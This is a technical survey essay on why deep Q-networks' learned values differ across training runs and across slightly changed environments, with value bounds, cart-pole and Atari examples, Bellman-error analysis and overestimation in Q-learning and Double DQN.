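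This doesn't contradict the theory. The best policy for the noisy game is, by definition, at least as good there as any policy from the quiet one, and an agent with unlimited training and suitably shrinking step sizes would find it. These agents had 1,000 episodes and a fixed step size of 0.05, so random jumps would have kept disturbing the values in their tables. A quiet game quite plausibly lets an agent learn more in the same number of episodes. *MDP Playground* (2019) reports a related pattern, in which noise in the transitions lowered agents' scores more during training than in later evaluations.

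Bono and colleagues attribute the effect to differences in what the agents explored. For each pair of agents, they measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two had visited in training. The agent trained without noise tended to do as well or better when this share was small, but the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better when it was large, probably because it had encountered situations in training that the other had not.

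This account explains why the agents from the quiet game don't always lose, but not why they should win. The correlation between the share of unshared pairs and the advantage of training without noise is 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. As Bono and colleagues define the two quantities, a positive correlation means that the quiet-game agents did better when exploration differed more, which contradicts their account. A sign error in a definition could explain this, and the comparison of group averages does agree with the account, but the correlations as reported don't support it.

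The evidence for DQN is thinner. A supplement describes 50 agents trained for 10,000 episodes on three Pac-Man layouts, with both the added noise and the teleporting ghosts. Bono and colleagues report that the results were consistent with those for tabular agents. However, the results are only score curves for one game, and the paper's discussion leaves open whether its conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning.

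Noisy training does not have to be a problem for DQN either. Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, trained agents on a small model of the climate and the economy. Each year, the agent decides whether to make renewable energy cheaper, slow economic growth, do both or do nothing. The researchers then added a little random noise to the model's parameters at the start of every episode, so the dynamics differed slightly each time.

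DQN and an extended version of it were relatively unaffected by the noise, while PPO and A2C struggled much more. Wolf and colleagues consider this promising for methods that learn from stored experience. But the noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the experiment used only three seeds, and A2C had also struggled without noise. All of these agents learned in the noisy model, so the experiment shows that DQN can learn under slightly varying dynamics. It doesn't test whether a frozen DQN would cope with a change it had never seen.

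### The missing comparison of Q-values

All of these results are about scores. No published study seems to have retrained DQN after a small physical change and then compared the old and new Q-values in the same states. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) comes closest. It reports training DQN and Double DQN on CartPole with gravity, the mass of the cart or the mass of the pole either halved or doubled, using ten seeds for each version. Both methods kept overestimating their returns in the altered versions. This compares learned values with real returns within each version, but it doesn't measure how far the values moved from one version to the next, and halving gravity is not a slight change.

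The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Train, say, 50 DQNs on ordinary CartPole and 50 on a version with a pole that is 5% longer. Save a few thousand states that agents reach in both versions, and record every network's Q-values in all of them. Then put the simulator into each saved state, try each action, and let the network's greedy policy play on from there, to measure the return it really gets. For an original network A and a retrained network B, the difference in any one value splits into two parts:

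$$Q_B - Q_A = (q_B - q_A) + (e_B - e_A)$$

Here $q$ is the true value of the network's greedy policy in the version of the environment it trained on, and $e$ is the network's error, $Q - q$. The first part reflects both the change in the physics and any change in the policy. Running both policies in both versions would separate these two effects.

The 50 runs per version matter because Q-values differ between runs even when only the seed changes. Suppose the learned value of some state has a standard deviation of 5 across runs. With five runs per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3.2, so a real shift of 2 would be hard to distinguish from seed variation. With 50 runs per version, the standard error is 1, and the shift would probably be detectable. The experimenters should also report the value level and the action gap separately, since a longer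 pole could change one without changing the other.

*Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that similar physical problems have similar optimal values. If this is true, large differences between the two groups of networks would point to learning errors, but we would first need to know how much a 5% longer pole can change the true values.

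## How much do the true values change when the dynamics change slightly?

In cart-pole, making the pole slightly longer changes the effect of every push, so the true values generally change too. When the next state is random and the change only shifts the probabilities of the possible next states, a short proof gives a bound on how much the values can change. The proof gives no useful bound in environments like cart-pole, where the current state and action determine the next state exactly. In these environments, the true values can differ sharply between almost identical states.

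### A limit on the change

Suppose an agent follows the same policy $\pi$ in two environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics, $p$ and $\hat p$. Let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be its expected returns from state $s$ under $p$ and $\hat p$.

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

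The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If a move always leads to square 3 in one environment, but slips to square 1 a tenth of the time in the other, the distance is 0.1. Let $\delta$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and let $R$ be the range of the values, the highest $\hat V$ minus the lowest.

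The immediate rewards are the same, so they cancel when we subtract one Bellman equation from the other. Write $p_\pi$ for the probability of each next state when $\pi$ chooses the action. Adding and subtracting the same term then gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(p_\pi - \hat p_\pi\big)\hat V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_\pi \big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the effect of one step under different dynamics. At worst, the change moves a share $\delta$ of the probability from the state with the highest value to the state with the lowest, so this part is at most $\gamma\delta R$. (*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the same step, with half the range multiplied by the undivided sum of differences.) The second sum is an average of the differences in the next states, so it is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$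 is the largest difference in any state. Therefore $D \le \gamma\delta R + \gamma D$, and

$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same limit holds for action values, because the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Swapping the two environments in the proof gives the same formula with the range of $V$, so we can use whichever range is smaller.

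With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. A change that redirects 0.1% of the probability at each step can therefore move a value by up to 9.9% of the range.

Results of this type go back to the "simulation lemma" that Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They used it to determine how accurately an agent must estimate the dynamics before it can rely on plans based on those estimates. Their lemma allows every transition probability and reward to be off by a small amount $\alpha$. To keep all values accurate to within $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ must be of the order of $(\varepsilon / NTG)^2$, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the number of steps that matter, and $G$ the largest return in that many steps. The bound depends on $N$ because small errors in many separate probabilities can add up. The formula above doesn't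 need $N$ because it uses total variation distance, which already includes the sum of these errors.

So far the policy has stayed fixed, but a change in dynamics can also change which policy is best. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, proved a similar limit for the optimal values of any environment with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1:

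$$\max_{s,a}\,|q_*^1 - q_*^2| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} |p_1 - p_2|$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size. This dependence is called *Lipschitz*, which means the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Earlier versions of the theorem had a constant that grew with the number of states, and Csáji and Monostori removed that factor.

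If there is a limit on how much any fixed policy's value can change between two environments, the same limit applies to the optimal values. Suppose a state's optimal value is higher in environment 1. The best policy from environment 1 loses at most that limit when run in environment 2, and the best policy for environment 2 does at least as well, so the two optimal values differ by at most that limit.

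If no optimal action value moves by more than $B$, the best action can only change in states where the action gap was at most $2B$. A slight change in the dynamics can therefore only reverse choices between actions with similar values. *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle, 2023) uses a related bound to motivate a measure of task similarity.

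### An agent that earns 1 until it fails

Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it works. After each step it fails with a small probability, and then it earns nothing ever again. It may also pause for a step, which earns 0 and carries the same risk. If $f$ is the chance of failure, the value of working satisfies $V = 1 + \gamma(1-f)V$, so

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-f)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

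| Chance of failure per step | Value of working | Value of pausing | Action gap | Drop in value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 1 | – |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 90.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 49.3 | 1 | 49.7 |

Adding a 1% chance of failure halves the value of working, but working remains the best action and the action gap stays at exactly 1. Two DQNs, one trained in each version, could both learn the true values perfectly and their Q-values would still differ by about 50.

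The limit is exact here because all the redirected probability goes from the best state to the worst, which is the worst case the proof allows for. For a 1% chance of failure, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the values in the environment with failures range from 0 to 50.25, so the limit is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 50.25 / 0.01 = 49.7$. If we used the range of 100 from the failure-free environment instead, the limit would be 99, about twice the real change.

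In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) use essentially the same example to show that their sharper limit can't be improved. They point out that a chance of failure acts like a lower discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of failure at each step, the effective discount factor is $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$, so the agent looks about 50 steps ahead instead of 100.

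They also explain why the usual formula is too generous for larger changes. It lets a share $\delta$ of the probability go astray at every step, without noticing that after enough steps this adds up to more than all of it. For rewards between 0 and 1 that don't change between the environments, their limit is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

Suppose values lie between 0 and 100, and a change in the dynamics moves 2% of the transition probability to different next states. The usual formula gives an upper bound of 198 on the change in the true values, even though they can't change by more than 100. Lobel and Parr's formula gives an upper bound of 66.

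Both formulas describe the worst case, and real changes can be much smaller. In the column game, a 10% chance of slipping lowered the values of moving down by at most 0.12, because a slip usually causes only a short detour. The formula, adjusted slightly because the rewards in that game depend on where the agent lands, allows a change of 1, which is the whole range of the values.

The worst-case limit is also too loose to be much use for Atari. Raising the probability of sticky actions from 0.25 to 0.30 shifts at most 5% of the probability between possible next states at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, even Lobel and Parr's limit would allow this shift to change a value by more than 80% of the largest possible value. The true values probably change much less than that, but confirming this would require measuring them.

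### When the next state is an exact number

Cart-pole is deterministic, so a push in a given state always leads to the same position, speed and angle. With a pole 5% longer, the same push leads to a slightly different angle. The total variation distance between the two outcomes is then 1, because all the probability falls on a different point in each environment. It would also be 1 if the second push sent the cart to the other end of the track. At a discount of 0.99, the first formula therefore gives a bound of 99 times the range of the values, which is too large to rule out any change.

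In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) illustrate the problem with a state that jumps up or down at random by a fixed amount. If the jump is 1 in one environment and 1.001 in the other, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. They recommend the *Wasserstein distance* instead, which is the average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 0.001.

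Their limit on the change in value for a fixed policy is

$$\frac{\gamma\, K_R\, \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the two dynamics and $K_R$ is the steepest slope of the reward. $K$ measures how much one step can increase the distance between two nearby states. A value of 1.05 means that the distance can grow by 5% per step.

The formula only works if $\gamma K$ is below 1, so with a discount of 0.99 the distance may grow by at most about 1% per step. A pole standing on its end is unlikely to meet this condition, since a slight tilt makes it tip further. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives a similar limit and notes that a small error in the next state doesn't guarantee a small error in the value if the value function can jump.

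Good control can help keep values smooth, because it may pull nearby states back together. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) proves that, for suitably well-behaved rewards, this kind of stability is equivalent to having value functions without sudden jumps. The values for the same pole could therefore be smooth under a policy that steadies it and very uneven under one that lets small differences grow.

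### Fractal value functions

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, studied what happens when nearby states do move apart quickly. They use the *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ from chaos theory. If two trajectories start a tiny distance apart, the distance grows roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps. Discounting meanwhile shrinks the weight of each later reward by $\gamma^t$. If $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, discounting wins and the value function has a finite slope. If $\lambda$ is above it, they can only guarantee that

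$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le C\,|s-s'|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} < 1.$$

If the exponent is below 1, the function can be continuous but have no slope, and its graph can look jagged at small scales.

One of their examples shows the effect in one dimension. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and the policy multiplies it by $\theta > 1$ at each step until it reaches the edge. The penalty at each step is the distance from 0. An agent that starts at 0 stays there and receives no penalty.

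Take $\theta = 1.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that starts a millionth away from 0 reaches the edge after 284 steps and incurs a cost of 1 at every step after that. Its total discounted cost is about 7.3, out of a possible 100. Starting a thousand times closer to 0 only reduces the total to about 1.8.

The theorem requires that the states be continuous and stay within a bounded region, that the agent run forever, and that the dynamics, the costs and the policy all be Lipschitz. The main version also requires a deterministic policy. Even then, the value function doesn't have to be jagged. If every step costs the same, the values are flat however chaotic the motion is, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-dimensional example, the value function fails to be smooth only at the starting point 0.

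They therefore also ran experiments on small neural-network policies with random weights, changing the weights by tiny amounts and simulating 1,000 steps to get the real discounted cost of each version. For a pendulum, the cost changed smoothly. For the acrobot, a two-part swinging arm, the estimated exponent was 0.43 at a discount of 0.9, and the curve became more jagged as the discount approached 0.99. For a hopping robot, the curve was almost straight at a discount of 0.8 and very rough at 0.99. A DQN that looks further ahead may therefore have to learn a much rougher function.

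Wang and colleagues varied the starting state and the policy's weights, not the physics. But we can treat the pole's length as an extra state variable that stays constant during an episode. A slightly longer pole is then a slightly different starting state, and their argument also applies if the dynamics depend smoothly on the length. The true value of a state could therefore be a jagged function of the pole's length.

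Real tasks end after a limited number of steps, and Wang and colleagues note that the objective is then smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. But it may still be too steep for that smoothness to help much in practice. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) gives a formula for how steep the return can be after $T$ steps. With a discount of 0.99 and distances that grow by 5% per step, the formula allows a slope over six billion times that of the reward after 500 steps.

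Rudd-Jones and colleagues also point out that the greedy policy in Q-learning is a step function, so it violates the requirement that the policy be Lipschitz. It pushes in opposite directions in two nearly identical states on either side of a decision boundary. The true values of a DQN's greedy policy can therefore have jumps, which the theorem of Wang and colleagues rules out for smoother policies.

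Optimal policies can have such values too. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs an environment with very simple dynamics whose optimal Q-function is a fractal with no slope anywhere. The environment is artificial, but it shows that simple dynamics don't guarantee simple optimal values.

### Removing the sources of error one by one

Wissmann, Hein and colleagues looked for this problem in cart-pole in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025). Researchers usually blame unstable Q-learning on bootstrapping, which can pass errors from one value to another, or on an inaccurate model. Wissmann and colleagues removed both to see whether the instability would go away.

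They collected 20,000 transitions from an agent that pushed the cart at random. The reward was 1 when the pole was upright and the cart centred, and it fell as the pole tilted or the cart moved off centre. They used Neural Fitted Q Iteration, an older method related to DQN, instead of DQN itself. In each round, it computes a target for every stored transition and fits a network to all the targets. The network took the four state variables and the action as input and had a single hidden layer of 64 units.

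To remove bootstrapping, the second version replaced the previous network's estimates in the targets with the total reward from simulated play. A learned model of cart-pole predicted what would happen if the greedy policy continued. This made training much more stable, but later rounds still replaced good policies with bad ones.

In the third version, the simulator's real equations replaced the learned model. Each target was now the true value of the current greedy policy, apart from an error of less than 0.005 from stopping after 1,000 steps. Performance drops became rarer but did not disappear. On average, only 28% of the 100 rounds produced a successful policy, meaning one that kept the pole up for at least 5,000 steps from all 1,000 test starts. In one run, the policy from round 18 balanced the pole perfectly, but the one from round 19 failed completely.

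To find out why, they saved the targets from each of the first 20 rounds and fitted 100 new networks to each round's targets, using different seeds. Although the networks in a round had the same data and the same nearly exact targets, their policies had widely different returns in almost every round. Neither training error nor held-out error predicted which policies would do well, and longer training did not help.

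These networks all had the same targets, whereas the DQNs trained on one fixed set of transitions each produced their own, so the differences here must have come from the fitting. Wissmann and colleagues measured returns but did not report how much the 100 sets of Q-values or actions differed.

Wissmann and colleagues then plotted the true Q-function at 10,000 pole angles, with the cart's position and both speeds set to 0. The values jumped up and down between neighbouring angles. The simulation had no randomness, so these jumps were not noise. The fitted network's values formed a smooth curve through the middle of them. They conclude that this averaging overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others, and that a few wrong pushes in a row are enough to drop the pole.

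Two hand-written policies, "always push left" and "push against the pole's angle", also had discontinuous values. The paper takes this as evidence that the jumps come from cart-pole itself and not from Q-learning. For the first policy, the explanation may be much simpler than chaos. A pole under a constant push soon falls, and a slightly different starting angle can make it fall one time step later, which adds one more reward. The value function would then have only a few jumps, which would make it much easier to learn than a fractal.

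### Is the learning task ill-posed?

Wissmann and colleagues argue that fitting a network to samples of a jagged function is an ill-posed problem. A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution depends continuously on the data. The true values of a given policy exist and are unique, even in cart-pole. Their objection is really that samples of a jagged function don't show how the function behaves between them. This difficulty is real but a matter of degree, and more data or a larger network might reduce it.

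We can't tell from this experiment how much the true values change. It used one task, one small network and one dataset, collected by an agent that pushed at random and so probably dropped the pole quickly. It also lacked a control version of the task with smooth values. If 100 networks fitted to smooth targets also produced very different policies, jaggedness would not be the main cause of the differences.

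The test for success was also very strict. No value in this task can exceed 100. Because of discounting, a policy that keeps the pole up for 500 steps and then drops it has a true starting value only about 0.7 lower than one that never drops it, yet only the second counts as a success. This could explain some of the failed rounds, but not a complete collapse like the one in round 19.

Random actions might also smooth the true values, since each value then averages over many slightly different futures. When Wissmann and colleagues made the policy act at random 5% of the time, the jumps became smaller but did not vanish. They don't state how many random simulations they averaged for each point, so some of the remaining roughness could be sampling noise.

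More randomness would smooth the values further, but too much can make learning fail. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, found that a method that learns its policy directly failed on a hopping task when its actions had too little noise, which left the landscape jagged, and when they had too much, which blurred away the good solution. Noise in the environment can also help. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that most practical tasks contain enough of it, from sensors or exploration for example, to make the distribution of outcomes change smoothly. They treat a fully deterministic system as a special case, and cart-pole without random actions is such a system.

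*One for All* (2026) reports a similar problem on a task from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the value function was highly discontinuous and difficult to fit. Rescaling the reward helped, so the designer of a task has some control over how hard its values are to learn. In theoretical work, *Continuous-Time q-Learning with Nonsmooth Value Functions* (2026) develops a version of Q-learning that can handle discontinuous rewards and policies under certain restrictions on the dynamics, so a rough value function doesn't make learning impossible in principle.

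Wissmann and colleagues found that, contrary to a common assumption, networks that fit nearly exact targets about equally well can produce very different policies. "Ill-posed" is too strong a word for this finding.

If the true values jump between neighbouring angles, this also affects the missing comparison between ordinary cart-pole and a version with a 5% longer pole. The difference at any single state could be large but mean very little, so the experimenters should first average the true values over many nearby states in each version.

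## How can two networks choose the same actions and assign them different values?

Adding the same amount to every value in a state, as with networks A and B earlier, is not the only change that preserves the greedy policy. Take any table of action values and, in each state $s$, multiply all the values by a positive number $k(s)$ and then add a number $b(s)$:

$$Q'(s,a) = k(s)\,Q(s,a) + b(s), \qquad k(s) > 0$$

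The values of all actions in a state change in the same way, so the best action stays the best and $Q'$ has the same greedy policy as $Q$. The multiplier and the added constant can differ from state to state. The table below shows the optimal values of the column game next to an altered version. I added 5 in square 1, multiplied by 10 in square 2, and divided by 10 and subtracted 2 in square 3.

| Square | Up, optimal | Down, optimal | Up, altered | Down, altered |
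|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 5.00 | 5.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 | −1.92 | −1.90 |

An agent with either table walks straight down and collects the reward, even though the altered values are lowest in square 3, one step from the reward. Adding a number changes only the value level, while multiplying also changes the action gap, which in square 3 shrank from 0.19 to 0.02.

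With more than two actions, the values can vary even more freely, because the order of the losing actions doesn't matter. Schaul and colleagues use an older term, *greedy region*, for the set of all value functions that share a greedy policy. They also mention the known result that a policy's true values lie in that policy's greedy region only if the policy is optimal. This is because a network that gave the true values of its own greedy policy in every state would satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. A DQN that plays suboptimally must therefore have some wrong values, though optimal play doesn't guarantee correct ones and is possible even when the values are wrong in every state.

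### Why training corrects the value level so slowly

Suppose every value in a network is 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.99. The training target includes the discounted value of the next state, so the target is $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$ too high. The network's value exceeds its target by only 0.1.

The *Bellman error* is the difference between a value and its target, averaged over the possible outcomes of the action. If every value is too high by a constant $c$, the Bellman error is $(1-\gamma)c$, which is 0.1 when $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If just one value were 10 too high and its target were correct, the Bellman error would be 10, and the squared error that training reduces would be 10,000 times larger.

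Errors of scale can be even harder to detect. If a network doubles all the optimal values, its Bellman error is

$$2q_* - \big(r + 2(q_* - r)\big) = r,$$

which is zero for every move that earns no reward. In the column game, the doubled table satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for five of the six moves.

The pull towards the right level is weak, but its effect accumulates. If a network matched its targets perfectly before each copy to the target network, each copy would shrink a constant error by 1%, and 69 copies would halve it. With the DQN settings in van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, which copy the network every 10,000 steps, halving the error would take 690,000 of the 50 million training steps. A constant error would therefore disappear during a full training run if nothing kept recreating it.

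The ends of episodes also help, because the target for the last move contains no later value and the full error of 10 appears there. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the last move would account for about 91% of the total squared error. But only about one in 31 minibatches of 32 transitions includes such a move, and the network can reduce this error by lowering only the values just before the end. The correction then has to spread back to earlier states through bootstrapping.

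### A small Bellman error with inaccurate values

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well the Bellman error indicates the *value error*, the difference between a learned value and the true one. They considered the values of a fixed policy. If $\Delta$ is the value error, the Bellman error is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

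The Bellman error is the value error at one state minus the discounted value error at the next, so the two mostly cancel when they have the same sign. Suppose one network's values are 100 too high everywhere and another's are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. With a discount factor of 0.99, both networks have an average absolute Bellman error of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this discount, the average value error can range from about half the average Bellman error to 100 times it.

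Networks' values can differ even more when the data are incomplete. In a game with no rewards, all true values are 0. But if the dataset contains only one move, from state 0 to state 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, a network that gives 99 in state 0 and 100 in state 1 satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on this dataset, as do infinitely many others. The replay memory of a DQN on Atari also leaves out most actions in most states.

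To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value networks for expert policies on five simulated robot tasks. They compared three methods:

- *Bellman residual minimization* adjusts both the value and its target to bring them together.
- *Fitted Q-evaluation* holds the target fixed for a while and adjusts only the value, as DQN does.
- *Monte Carlo* training fits the returns that the policy really obtained, without bootstrapping.

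One experiment used data from a single run of 1,000 steps, with no missing transitions. The table shows each method's average Bellman error, then its average value error.

| Task | Residual minimization | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
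| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the method with the smallest Bellman error had the least accurate values, and the method with the largest Bellman error had the most accurate values. For residual minimization, the value error was 38 to 77 times the Bellman error. If every value were off by the same amount, the ratio would be 100, so most of the value error must have been shared by successive states.

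Bellman error was an even worse guide to value error when the data came from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Fujimoto and colleagues added a lot of noise to the HalfCheetah policy that collected the data. Residual minimization then reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.09, but its values were off by half the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 144 and was off by only a quarter of the average true value.

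These results are less worrying for DQN than they may seem, because fitted Q-evaluation, the closest of the three to DQN, did fairly well. The Bellman error was also more informative when the comparison included only networks trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data. Its correlation with the value error was then above 0.7 in nine of the ten combinations of method and task. The expert policies always take the same action in a given state, so tests on their own data can't separate errors in the value level from errors in the action gap.

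### Overestimation from the maximum

One process keeps pushing the value level up during training. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced it to the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose four actions are all worth exactly 5, and the network's estimates are off by random amounts between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but the target uses the highest of the four estimates, which is 5.6 on average. With $n$ equally good actions and errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the average excess is

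$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The excess is smaller when the actions have different true values, and it vanishes when the best action is so far ahead that the errors can't change the order.

Bootstrapping then compounds this excess. If the excess is 0.6 in every state, the error $b$ in the learned values settles where $b = 0.99\,(b + 0.6)$, which gives $b = 59.4$. In this extreme case, errors of at most 1 raise every value by about 59. The agent earns no less reward, because all its actions are equally good and the increase is the same everywhere.

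Taking the highest of several value estimates can overstate the true value even without random noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver fitted a separate curve for each of ten equally good actions, using the exact values at a sample of states. The highest curve was above the true value at almost every state, because each curve was wrong in different places between the sampled states.

They also compared DQN's learned values on Atari with the discounted returns its trained policies obtained. The learned values were too high in all 49 games. This did little harm in Pong, where they describe DQN's play as optimal, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the score fell as the estimates rose sharply.

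Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from the target network. An estimate that is too high by chance in one network is then less likely to be too high in the other. On Asterix, the score rose from about 6,000 to 15,000. This suggests that overestimation was harming DQN's play, but it doesn't show that high values are harmful in themselves, because the new target also changes how the actions compare with each other. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that raising all values equally would preserve the agent's preferences, whereas real overestimation differs between states and actions. *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning* (Xue, Kudenko and Khosla, 2026) makes the same distinction.

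Thrun and Schwartz show how a bias can become uneven near a goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The target for the final move is then exactly 1, so it has no bias. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.067 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the move before the final one is therefore $0.99 \times 1.067 = 1.056$. Being two moves from the goal looks better than being one move away, so an agent next to the goal may step back instead of entering it. In their worst case, the discount factor has to be below about 0.94 to prevent this.

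In a simulated robot task, even the most successful method failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

Double DQN does not eliminate overestimation. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained it on 57 Atari games with five seeds each and compared its values with the returns it obtained. On average, the values were too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two sets of values, each supplying the targets for the other.

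When the two sets of value estimates shared most of one network, overestimation fell in 42 games and scores rose in 47. When each set had its own network, the values were often too low. Both versions still outscored Double DQN overall, by 31% with the shared network and 23% with separate ones. So changing the network design can turn overestimates into underestimates while the agent still plays well. But Nagarajan, White and Machado measured scores and average value errors, so we don't know how often the two versions chose the same actions.

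### Learned values next to exact ones

On Atari, researchers have to estimate true values by playing the game. In *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020), Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina chose two tasks small enough that they could calculate the optimal values exactly. They trained a standard DQN program with the double and dueling improvements.

In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. The optimal values range from 0 in a hole to 100 at the goal. The network's greedy action was optimal in all 11 squares where the choice matters, but the network overestimated that action's value by 0.9 to 5.1. Its estimates for the other actions were off by as much as 17.9.

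In TrafficLight, up to five cars wait in each of two lanes, and the agent decides at each step whether to keep the light as it is or switch to the next phase. The penalty at each step is the sum of the squared lengths of the queues. These are some of the values after a million training steps, for states in which the horizontal lane has a green light:

| Cars waiting (horizontal, vertical) | Switch, learned | Continue, learned | Switch, optimal | Continue, optimal |
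|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | −1,651 | −1,596 | −1,773 | −1,698 |
| 1, 5 | −1,525 | −1,549 | −1,614 | −1,623 |
| 2, 0 | −1,288 | −763 | −1,457 | −1,410 |
| 0, 2 | −1,243 | −1,139 | −1,472 | −1,490 |

The network picks the right action in the first three rows. In the last row it keeps the light green for an empty lane while two cars wait in the other.

Andrews and colleagues list 16 states. In each one, the learned values are too high, by 35 to 663, while the optimal action gaps are only 7 to 84. Even so, the network ranks the two actions correctly in 14 of the states.

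In the ten listed states with at least four cars, the errors of the two actions differ by at most 64, so much of the error is common to both actions and doesn't affect which one the network chooses. In the six listed states with one or two cars, the errors differ by 120 to 480, and both wrong choices are in these states. The list is only a sample of the task's 144 states, so these counts may not be representative.

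Andrews and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to the small action gaps, which they say arise because actions in TrafficLight are reversible. An agent that switches the light by mistake can return to the old phase within three steps, so no single action does much harm. In FrozenLake, by contrast, an agent that falls into a hole loses everything, and a rough value estimate is enough to avoid that.

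In other methods too, value networks can be useful despite large errors. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined PPO and TRPO, whose value networks don't choose actions. During training, both methods subtract the estimated value of a state from the return that followed, which makes the policy updates less noisy. Subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, so an estimate that is too high or too low doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

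On a simulated walking task, the value networks matched their training targets well, even on data they had not trained on. But those targets were computed partly from the networks' own earlier estimates, and the values differed from the real returns by about 50%. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues report that agents trained with a value network earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

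### Similar policies with different true values

A large difference between two networks' values is not always an error. Their policies may agree in almost every state and still have different true values, because a few different choices can be costly. The *performance difference lemma* gives the exact relationship. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, then for any two policies in the same environment

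$$V_{\pi_2}(s_0) - V_{\pi_1}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_2,\; a \sim \pi_2}\big[\,q_{\pi_1}(s,a) - V_{\pi_1}(s)\,\big].$$

The term in brackets is the gain or loss from taking policy 2's action once and then following policy 1. The formula averages it over $d_2$, the states that policy 2 visits from $s_0$, giving earlier steps more weight.

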